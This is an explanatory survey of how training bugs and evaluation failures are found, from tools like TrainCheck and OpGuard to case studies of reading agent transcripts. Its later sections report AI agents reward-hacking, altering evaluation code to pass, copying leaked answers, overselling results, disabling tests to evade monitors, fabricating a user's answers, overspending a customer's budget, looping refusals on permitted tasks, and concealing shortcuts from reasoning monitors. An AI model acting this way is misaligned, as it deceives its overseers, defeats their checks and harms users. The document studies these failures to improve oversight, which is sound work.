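To catch such errors, Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which checks a run against rules that should hold at every step. TrainCheck derives these rules automatically from records of several healthy training programs. The records include the library functions each program calls and a short code, called a hash, for each array of weights. TrainCheck searches them for five kinds of regularity, such as two arrays that are always equal or an optimizer call that always changes the weights.

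Many useful rules hold only under certain conditions. In the sample records behind the BLOOM rule, about 38 pairs of weight arrays on different GPUs differed for every pair that matched, because most layers were split into pieces. A filter that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule. TrainCheck instead looks for a feature that separates the matches from the mismatches. Here it found a setting that marks a layer as unsplit, so the rule became that copies of an unsplit layer must be identical. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on only two GPUs.

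When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect at the second step and TrainCheck reported a broken rule at the third. Even a difference of 0.00000001 in a single weight would have triggered the report.

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Automatic alarms on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught two, and in both the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck missed a run that ended early because the number of steps was miscounted, and a fault in the code that saved checkpoints. It also helped find six new bugs in open-source libraries.

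The result is impressive, though the conditions favoured TrainCheck. Its makers chose the errors, including six they had studied while designing it, and they learned the rules from official examples for the relevant software. When they instead learned rules from five randomly chosen tutorial programs, TrainCheck caught on average 76 per cent of the errors it had caught before. Most of the misses occurred because none of the five programs used the broken feature.

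### Comparing two runs bit by bit

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at ByteDance and the tool that eventually resolved it. Engineers were training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs when, after more than 3,000 steps, an alert on the gradient norm indicated a problem. Experts spent five days rerunning the job, switching features on and off and replacing kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, without finding the cause.

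The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the order in which simultaneous operations finished. It occurred in a kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token. Certain rare combinations of tokens caused the kernel to corrupt a few rows. The next step read the damaged rows and spread the error to other GPUs.

Zhou and colleagues compared the loss with that of a correct run. The two were identical up to step 3,080, and at step 3,081 they differed by about 0.00001. The loss was then between 4.2 and 4.8, and on a chart 1,000 pixels high that covers this range, the difference is about a sixtieth of a pixel. By the time the curves visibly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers, so the separation gave little indication of where the fault had started.

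OpGuard looks for the first operation at which two runs produce different numbers. Engineers start both runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data and random seeds. They also have to fix the order in which the GPUs add numbers. Otherwise even two runs without faults would soon produce different numbers, because computers round each sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008 and a total of 1.01.

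A short trial run then identifies the operations that both runs share, such as a layer norm or an attention block. During the main run, OpGuard computes a small fingerprint from all the bits entering and leaving each of these operations. Afterwards it lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for operations that ran in a slightly different order, and reports the first mismatch. Everything before that point matched, so engineers can leave it out of their search.

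For the race condition, this took about 15 minutes of an engineer's time. The faulty kernel was in PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training models, and the bug was seven years old. Teams had dashboards throughout those years, but few would have had an identical healthy run to compare against, and a difference of 0.00001 would have looked like ordinary rounding.

ByteDance used OpGuard on 20 production failures over eight months, and Zhou and colleagues report that it located the faulty operation, or the first one to use its output, every time. In the 11 cases with reliable records, the median time to a diagnosis was four days by hand and five minutes with OpGuard. The five-minute figure is based on engineers' estimates of their time in the viewer and excludes the time needed to rerun the job. OpGuard also found the first wrong operation in eight of ten bugs from open-source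 projects.

Covering nearly every operation was important. When the researchers cut coverage to 40 hand-picked points, OpGuard pinpointed only two of the 20 production faults.

### Chips that miscalculate

Processors occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which is known as silent data corruption. One such error at ByteDance flipped a single bit and sent a token to the wrong group of experts, the specialised sub-networks within a model. Around 30 operations later, the sizes of two arrays no longer matched. Engineers had spent 14 days investigating the problem by hand. With OpGuard, the investigation took half an hour, most of it spent confirming that the hardware was at fault.

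A lighter version of OpGuard runs continuously during training and checks the numbers only where GPUs exchange them. Zhou and colleagues report that it found 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks before training. The company had relied mainly on those checks, which were evidently too short or too unlike real training to trigger the faults.

A corrupted run can have almost the same loss as a healthy one while its weights drift towards different values. Replaying the run on fewer machines may not reveal the fault either. One failure in a job on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers reran the job on 512, because the smaller set did not include the faulty machine.

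### Why a fault can leave the curve unchanged

The race condition and the flipped bit were hard to see because the loss is averaged over a whole batch, so a few wrong numbers hardly change it. Averaging did not hide BLOOM's fault, which was a disagreement between copies that no curve on the dashboard measured. The loss there accurately measured a model that worked. SmolLM3's loss was measurably too high, but the team had nothing to compare it with.

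More detailed measurements would not have solved every one of these problems. If the SmolLM3 team had compared two runs bit by bit, and both had repeated the seed, the runs would have matched perfectly and the team would have missed the bug. TrainCheck has a similar weakness, because it treats whatever its sample programs do as correct. Benchmark scores are much cruder than either, but they exposed the seed bug because the scores used for comparison came from a model without it.

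Exact comparison can also be useful with ordinary dashboard quantities. Argonne National Laboratory updated its training software 46 times in seven weeks, and its *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes the test for each update. The engineers run 50 steps under fixed conditions and accept the update only if the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use exactly match those of an earlier run. An update fails even if the difference is too small to see on a chart. The test would still miss a fault like ByteDance's, which first appeared after 3,000 steps, and any fault already in the earlier run.

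### Two bugs that spread across many projects

In April 2021 Tanel Pärnamaa, a machine learning engineer, published a blog post about a bug in programs that combined PyTorch with NumPy, a standard library for numerical work. Many of these programs alter each training picture at random, for example by shifting it a few pixels, to make the training data more varied. To save time, PyTorch prepares pictures in several worker processes. On Linux, each worker normally began as a copy of the main program, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. PyTorch gave its own generator a different seed in each worker but did not reseed NumPy's.

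Four data-loading workers could produce the same "random" numbers. If the first worker shifted its pictures by 7, 2 and 11 pixels, the other three did too. The program usually started new workers from the same state in every epoch, so the shifts repeated. The loss still fell because the pictures and labels were all valid, but the model trained on less varied pictures than its developers intended.

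Pärnamaa downloaded more than 100,000 code repositories that used PyTorch and kept those that used NumPy's random numbers while loading data and were simple enough for a program to analyse. More than 95 per cent of this smaller group had the bug, including PyTorch's official tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

The bug had been possible since PyTorch's first public release in early 2017, which makes the lag about four years if one counts to Pärnamaa's post. But users had discussed the problem on PyTorch's issue tracker by 2018, and the documentation included a warning. Pärnamaa himself had met the bug before and fallen for it again. Individuals noticed it fairly early, then, and what took years was for the knowledge to reach everyone else. Printing the random numbers from two workers side by side is enough to expose it. PyTorch changed the default later in 2021 to give each worker a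 different NumPy seed, which protected people who had never heard of the problem. (One of the 20 errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced was a case of data-loading workers sharing a seed, and TrainCheck caught it.)

The second bug concerned gradient accumulation, a way to train with large batches on a GPU that has too little memory for them. The program splits the batch into smaller groups, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and only then updates the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once, but in several popular libraries it wasn't, because they averaged the loss within each group and then averaged those averages.

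Suppose one group contains 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the other contains 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The total loss is 30 + 90 = 120 over 100 tokens, so the true average is 1.2. The average of the two group averages is 2. In general, if group *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens with a total loss of *S*ᵢ, and there are *G* groups, the two calculations are

full batch: (*S*₁ + … + *S*_G) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*_G)

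accumulated: (*S*₁/*n*₁ + … + *S*_G/*n*_G) / *G*

They always agree when every group has the same number of tokens, which is usual in early training, where programs pack text into blocks of equal length. They generally disagree in later training, which uses questions and answers of different lengths. In the example, each token in the short group counts nine times as much as each token in the long group.

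Zhaofeng Wu reported the problem to Hugging Face in 2021, but the faulty method remained in common use. In October 2024 Benjamin Marie noticed that runs with gradient accumulation had a higher loss than runs that processed the same batches whole. Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the training library Unsloth, explained the cause and publicised it. Hugging Face began correcting its own library within days, nearly three years after Wu's report and even longer after the fault first appeared.

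An ordinary loss chart could reveal this bug if it showed runs with and without gradient accumulation. Many users could not easily make that comparison, because they used accumulation when the full batch did not fit on their GPU. They could have made it on a smaller model, but only if they already doubted a technique that people generally described as equivalent to using the full batch. Users who did see a small gap between the curves could plausibly attribute it to rounding.

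The old calculation gave each token a weight that depended on how the program happened to divide the batch. Two users with the same data and settings could therefore train different models because one had a larger GPU. Some people defended the calculation as a reasonable choice, since it gave short texts more influence, but it is hard to believe that anyone wanted the results to depend on GPU size.

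### Progress displays and error detectors

The dashboards that missed these faults were designed to track progress, but the way people use a tool can influence which failures they notice. Jiang and colleagues agree that loss and accuracy "are not designed for error detection", but they also found that developers mainly rely on these measurements to notice errors. Engineers at ByteDance routinely compared loss curves to decide whether a run was sound.

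A more practical objection is that detailed monitoring slows training down. The cost depends heavily on what the program records:

| Monitoring | Training time compared with none |
|---|---|
| OpGuard, only where GPUs exchange numbers | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| OpGuard, usual setting for debugging | 1.25 to 1.45 times |
| OpGuard, every operation | about 1.8 to 1.95 times |
| A tracer that makes all GPUs wait for each other | about 3.75 times |
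| Saving every array of numbers in full | about 3,000 times |

BLOOM took about three and a half months to train. The lightest setting would have added a day at most, while the usual debugging setting would have added roughly four to seven weeks. Few teams would accept a delay of weeks for a run that looks healthy. ByteDance's engineers try simpler remedies first and turn to the slower settings when those fail, so somebody still has to notice a symptom before the detailed comparison begins. TrainCheck typically adds less than 2 per cent to running time, though it slowed one very small program by 60 per cent. It keeps the slowdown low by checking about 100 of some 3,000 rules.

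Monitoring can hide the fault engineers are looking for. A race condition depends on timing, and the tracer that made the GPUs wait changed the timing. Four of ByteDance's 20 bugs stopped appearing when the researchers used the tracer.

False alarms are manageable with TrainCheck and OpGuard. TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2 per cent on 63 programs with no known bugs, after learning from five or six examples. In one real investigation, 48 of its 100 warnings were irrelevant, but these fell into a few groups that the researchers could dismiss quickly. OpGuard usually reports between two and ten harmless differences when a team first applies it to a new model, and an engineer can check each in two or three minutes. Standard methods for detecting anomalies in the loss did worse. Jiang and colleagues could not stop them from raising alarms throughout training, even with tuning, partly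 because a healthy loss falls quickly at the start.

Comparing BLOOM's four layer norms, printing the random numbers from two data-loading workers, and training a small model with and without gradient accumulation are checks that take minutes. A team that thought of them could have run them before training began. Monitoring overhead is a good reason not to fingerprint every operation in every run, but it can't explain why nobody ran these checks.

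## Case histories: failures found by watching agents and reading transcripts

A model can train without a fault and still earn its score in a way nobody wanted. When the model is an agent, the evidence is often in what it did during the task, so somebody has to watch a video of it or read its transcript. People who did this found that some scores were too high because agents had taken shortcuts, and others were too low because the test was faulty or the agent had never tried.

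### A boat that never finished the race

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Here the reward was the game's score. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but the team assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

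OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It drove in a circle and timed its turns to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

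On a training dashboard, this would have looked like success, because the reward rose above the human level. A viewer with no technical training can see the problem in a few seconds of video. OpenAI's account doesn't record whether someone first noticed the circling on screen or became suspicious of the score. Logging the number of finished races would also have revealed the failure. The scoring flaw had existed since the game was made, but the failure began only when OpenAI trained an agent that exploited the flaw, so people had little time to overlook the failure.

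### A reward with its sign reversed

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Human labellers chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices as a reward *r*, and the language model trained to increase *r*. A penalty kept the text natural by discouraging the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives a continuation *y* a probability proportional to

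*ρ*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where *ρ*(*y*) is the original model's probability and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *β* is 1 and two continuations were equally likely at first. If one has a reward of 2 and the other of −2, the trained model will choose the first about 55 times as often.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. In effect, *r* became −*r* in the formula, and the trained model would now choose the worse continuation 55 times as often as the better one. Because the labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

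Anyone who read a single sample would have noticed the problem, but a plot of the quantity the program was maximising could have looked normal. The bug was new and did not go unnoticed for long, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The labellers had probably seen the text by then, but they could not stop the run and had no connection to the people who could. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker halt the production line.

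The same researchers also trained a model to summarise texts, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But when the researchers compared the summaries with their sources, they found that the model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for the posts and 98 per cent for the articles. Copying kept the summaries truthful, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. They suspect that labellers favoured copied text because it is quick to check. A person who reads only the summary can't see the copying, since each sentence is good English and true.

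### Reward hacking in METR's tests

Language-model agents can write and run programs, which gives them many more ways to reward-hack, or score well without doing the task. In 2025 METR tested OpenAI's model o3 before its release on two sets of tasks, HCAST (mostly software work) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 per cent of the HCAST runs, though METR may have missed some cases. The rate on RE-Bench was about 30 per cent, more than 43 times as high, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run.

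METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may also have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the scaffolds differed.

The sampling formula implies that someone would need to read 427 random HCAST transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such case, even if they recognised every one. They would need only nine on RE-Bench, and one on the worst task. Two careful people who each read a dozen transcripts of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

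In some runs, agents altered the evaluation code to report success, which could not be detected from the score alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes METR's cases in a survey of failures that people documented by reading logs. It also cites the 2024 RE-Bench paper for agents that returned hard-coded solutions. METR therefore had a reason to look, and that prior suspicion deserves some of the credit for the discovery. The exposed scoring function was older than o3, but METR also found similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This points more to a change in how recent models behave than to a failure that people had overlooked for years.

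### Answers within reach

In SWE-bench, the set of programming tasks from which SWE-bench Verified comes, agents receive a software project as it was before its developers fixed a real bug, and must repair that bug. In 2025 Jacob Kahn, Felix Kreuk and others reported in issue 465 on the benchmark's public tracker that agents could use the project's version history to reach later versions of the code, including the correct repair. An agent that copied the repair received the same score as one that worked it out.

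The benchmark came out in 2023, so this loophole may have been open for about two years. Anyone could have checked for it by listing the version history in one of the test environments, without running an agent, but apparently nobody thought to do so until agents used the loophole. The transcripts were useful mainly because they showed people where to look.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes a review at CAISI, the US government centre. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, whose cybersecurity tasks each require the agent to find a hidden string of text. Reviewers found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with a solution published online, and one in which o3 did. They identified none for the other models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit CAISI's warning that more capable models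 may find new ways to cheat. Reviewers could easily have missed these cases in a small sample, and CAISI recommends AI-based tools partly because spot checks may miss rare behaviour.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They used Docent to search 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer in a research paper or in a copy of the benchmark on the sharing site Hugging Face.

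Agents did not always cheat when they came across the answer. In one run Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer and continued without it, and in another GPT-4.1 decided not to use what it had found. A keyword search for the benchmark's name would flag these runs along with the dishonest ones, so a reader has to follow what the agent did next to tell them apart.

The team's most expensive discovery was about a scaffold for tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The scaffold, which came with the benchmark's official code, showed the agent worked examples before each task. Docent's results led the team to the file of examples, which contained real tasks from the test. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard them all.

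Kapoor and colleagues write that the leak would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis. That may be true of their project, but a short script comparing the example file with the test file would have found the overlap before the first run. The leak did not depend on how capable the models were. People who use official code have little reason to check it.

The transcripts also showed how much the failed runs differed. A benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number. In an airline task, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 spent $2,010 of a customer's money when the budget was $1,000, and charged it to the wrong payment method.

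### A model that refused to start

A low score can mean that an agent lacked a skill or that something prevented it from using the skill. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a review of 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tests, in which nine unnamed models from two developers each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. The institute usually reported the share of tasks a model solved at least once. By this measure, the newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the tasks, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

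The team first read a selection of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They noticed that one model, which they called B4, often refused to take part and entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers. They then plotted the lengths of all the transcripts. About 30 per cent of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95 per cent of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

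The scaffold made the loop possible by setting no limit on submissions and prompting the model again after each wrong one. B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. In at least 30 per cent of its attempts, B4 did not engage with the task, so the institute could not tell from those attempts what the model could do.

Anyone who read nine random transcripts of B4 would have had a 96 per cent chance of seeing a refusal, so researchers could notice the problem without a special tool, just by reading. Measuring it was harder, and different methods gave different impressions. A keyword search found a standard refusal in 10 per cent of the transcripts of another model, B5, but when the team had a language model label individual messages from a smaller set of tasks, it flagged hardly any of B5's.

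The team also found models that gave up partway. Some stopped using their tools and wrote long messages of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". Two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the team had set it to high. These problems were recent, since the oldest of the nine models dated from February 2024, but they came from how developers had trained the models and how the models worked with the scaffold, not from greater ability.

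### Half the tasks in tau-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues studied one benchmark, tau-bench, in enough detail to show both kinds of error. The company Sierra published tau-bench in 2024, and its airline version has 50 tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help by looking up and changing bookings in a database while following a written policy. The researchers analysed runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

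The benchmark's usual measure is consistent success, the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent made *n*ᵢ attempts at task *i* and succeeded in *c*ᵢ of them, the estimate over *T* tasks is

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σᵢ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*ᵢ, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain only successes. With five attempts at each task and *k* = 5, a task counts only if all five succeeded. The measure is strict, and an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every task would be expected to score only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

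The researchers first searched the results for tasks on which fewer than 5 per cent of all runs succeeded, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. Stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard, so their doing worse suggests a fault in the task.

They used these tasks to write instructions for two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the transcripts through Docent. For each failed run, the models checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy and then whether it had done what the customer asked. If it had done both, they looked for a fault in the benchmark that could explain the failure. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed.

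| Kind of flaw | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires the agent to cancel a basic economy booking that the policy does not allow it to cancel |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions do not specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

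An agent that followed the policy in one of the first nine tasks would fail for doing its job properly.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 flawed tasks from the original 50, average consistent success rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. The average agent consistently solved 10.4 of the 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so nearly all the tasks it solved were sound ones. The score nearly doubled because the total number of tasks halved.

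The result therefore depends heavily on whether the removed tasks were flawed. The researchers had used low success as a warning sign, and removing the 25 hardest tasks from a good benchmark would also raise the average. The best evidence that they chose correctly is a 2025 review of the same tasks by Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, which Kirgis and colleagues learned of only after finishing their own. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

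The two-reader method estimates that there were 30 flawed tasks (25 × 24 / 20), of which the two teams together had flagged 29. Both teams would have found the most obvious contradictions, so their findings were not fully independent. They also disagreed about nine tasks, some of which may be sound. Even so, around half of the benchmark appears to have been unusable.

The transcripts also revealed a weakness that the score did not show. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent for something the policy forbade. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same rate of consistent success, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline that compared only their scores would miss this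 difference. Thirteen tasks are limited evidence of how an agent would treat real customers, but a fourfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

A patient reader could have found the faulty answer keys in 2024 by comparing each one with the policy, without running an agent. People knew about some of the faults by 2025, when Kapoor and colleagues mentioned that a newer version of tau-bench had fixed several known problems. Better agents made the rest easier to find. A weak agent also fails many sound tasks, so its failures reveal little about which tasks are broken.

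### Objections to reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues reply to three objections. One is that benchmark makers should build better tests, which would make log analysis unnecessary. They agree in principle, but answer that nobody can foresee every shortcut in a long, open-ended task. Their tau-bench case partly supports the objection, because a careful review of the answer keys would have caught many of the benchmark's flaws before anyone ran an agent. Their reply is more convincing for SWE-bench, where the loophole was in the task environment and a review of the task descriptions would have missed it.

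Evaluators need to know how an agent succeeded, even if they care only about results and count success by an unexpected route, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copies a developer's repair from the version history passes the test but can't do the same with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The third and most practical objection is that people can't read millions of tokens, so they hand the reading to language models, whose judgements need checking in turn. This costs money that could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that a judge model reads each transcript only a few times. They believe a close reading of a few logs is worth more than additional runs. More runs of tau-bench would not have helped, since they would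 only have measured the wrong score more precisely. But the two judge models flagged many tasks that the researchers then cleared, so the method needed people to check the flagged tasks by hand.

Log analysis has corrected other low scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent on HCAST, and overly strict numerical limits that understated Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results.

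### Coding sessions without a score

Ordinary work usually has no benchmark score, and a user who doesn't read the transcript depends on the agent's own account of what it did. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers.

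Transluce had a language model look for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversold its work if its report would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. It evaded monitoring if it weakened or skipped a check on its work without permission, for instance by disabling a test. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or was especially blatant, and a second model tried to argue against each severe verdict.

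| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The gap between the two sets of sessions means that one rate may not describe all coding agents. A single user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained explicit rules for code review, which gave agents more rules to break. A user with no checks would show no evasion on this measure, because agents would have nothing to evade.

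In one session, an agent used a tool for asking the user planning questions, but the tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them in a file as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user was confused, because nobody had asked them anything, and questioned where the answers had come from. They could catch the fabrication without a transcript viewer because they knew what they had decided. A false statement that the tests had passed would be much harder for a user to catch that way.

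Transcripts have limits here too. A reader has to check the whole record to confirm that an agent left something out, which is harder than finding a false statement. Transluce could not always judge how much a skipped test mattered without the full program. Some users also seemed content for the agent to bypass a rule, and kept giving it work afterward.

Agents have done this kind of work for only a short time, so the behaviour can't have gone unseen for many years. The study can't show whether more capable models do it more or less often, because developers chose different models for different tasks.

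### What written reasoning can leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. People looking for reward hacking often start with this text because an agent may state there that it is about to take a shortcut. The reasoning can also reveal plans that the agent never carries out. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 considered underperforming on purpose but then answered honestly, so the answer alone would not have shown that it had considered this.

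Training could make a model's written reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

If a model took shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning, reading more of that reasoning would not reveal them, unlike failures missed only because nobody had read the transcript. To count these shortcuts, the developer would have to recognise them from other evidence, such as the model's actions or its final work.

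There is some evidence that written reasoning remains useful for detecting shortcuts when they are complicated. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. However, a model can take a simple shortcut without writing anything down, and METR's result does not show how much a model would still write about a complicated one after being penalised for this in training.

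## Experiments: what people find with and without a tool

The people in a case history used the tools they had, so nobody knows what they would have found without those tools. Experiments can compare what people find with and without a tool, and many experimenters plant the fault themselves so that they know the right answer.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

One of the best-known examples comes from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME. LIME explains a single prediction by hiding different parts of a picture, recording how the prediction changes, and marking the parts that mattered most. The researchers tested it on a model that told huskies from wolves. They had deliberately trained the model on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow.

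"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment in which 27 graduate students saw ten predictions from a model that classified photos as wolves or huskies. The model misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, and got the other eight right. Ten students said they trusted the model, and 12 named snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

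The explanations very likely helped, but no comparison group looked at the predictions twice without them, so a second look may account for part of the change. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

The researchers in this experiment deliberately chose training images in which the wolves appeared with snow, but people often retell it as the discovery that a real classifier had confused wolves with snow. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a case of LIME showing a network's reliance on snow, without mentioning how the images were chosen. The copyright tag on the Pascal VOC horse images is a better example of a discovery, because it was in the data before anyone looked for it.

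### Faults that participants did not know about

Adebayo, who had earlier led the sanity checks on heat maps, wanted to know whether explanations help people find a fault they don't already suspect. The team altered the training pictures of one class by adding a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on this spurious signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the altered class. They called a model faulty if more than 85 per cent switched, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did.

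Two hundred people then judged models that classified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group about the possible spurious signals, but not the others. Participants saw either a model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

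The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which makes many noisy copies of a picture, measures how strongly the prediction responds to each pixel in each copy, and averages the results. The concept scores came from TCAV. The user collects pictures that share a feature, such as a tag or floppy ears, and TCAV finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates them from other pictures. The score measures whether moving in that direction makes a given class more likely. The third kind of explanation ranked the training pictures by influence, an estimate of how much the loss on a test picture would change if a training picture were given more weight.

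Median recommendations, from 1 to 5:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the groups unaware of the signals clearly rejected the faulty model. With any of the explanations, these groups' median rating of it fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training pictures had the same effect on ratings of the model without the fault, so they may just have made people more cautious. Among people who knew about the signals, only those given concept scores rated the faulty model below the middle.

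The word "ineffective" in the title is a little stronger than the table supports. Even without a warning, people with heat maps or concept scores rated the sound model one point above the faulty one. This is weak evidence, though, because people who had a warning but saw only predictions preferred the faulty model by the same margin.

Heat maps may have done poorly because they marked the tag whether or not the model used it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of tagged dog pictures with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad's maps averaged 0.76 for faulty models and 0.73 for sound ones, so a user who knew about the tag and saw it highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. For the blurred background, the score for faulty models was only 0.30, which means the maps mostly missed the blur.

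Concept scores have a different weakness because somebody has to think of the concept first. A person who never suspects tags won't collect pictures of them, and the scores for other concepts did not reveal the fault. The team also tried a method that cuts pictures into pieces and proposes the pieces as concepts. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

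Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contained more information than people could see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones using the explanations from 70 of each, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

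On one dataset, the classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time when it read heat maps. It did about as well on pictures that had no planted signal and came from unaffected classes, where the researchers could see nothing unusual in the maps. On the other dataset its accuracy with heat maps was between 72 and 83 per cent. Concept explanations generally gave the lowest accuracy, though they had helped people most in the earlier study. (The two teams used different concept methods.)

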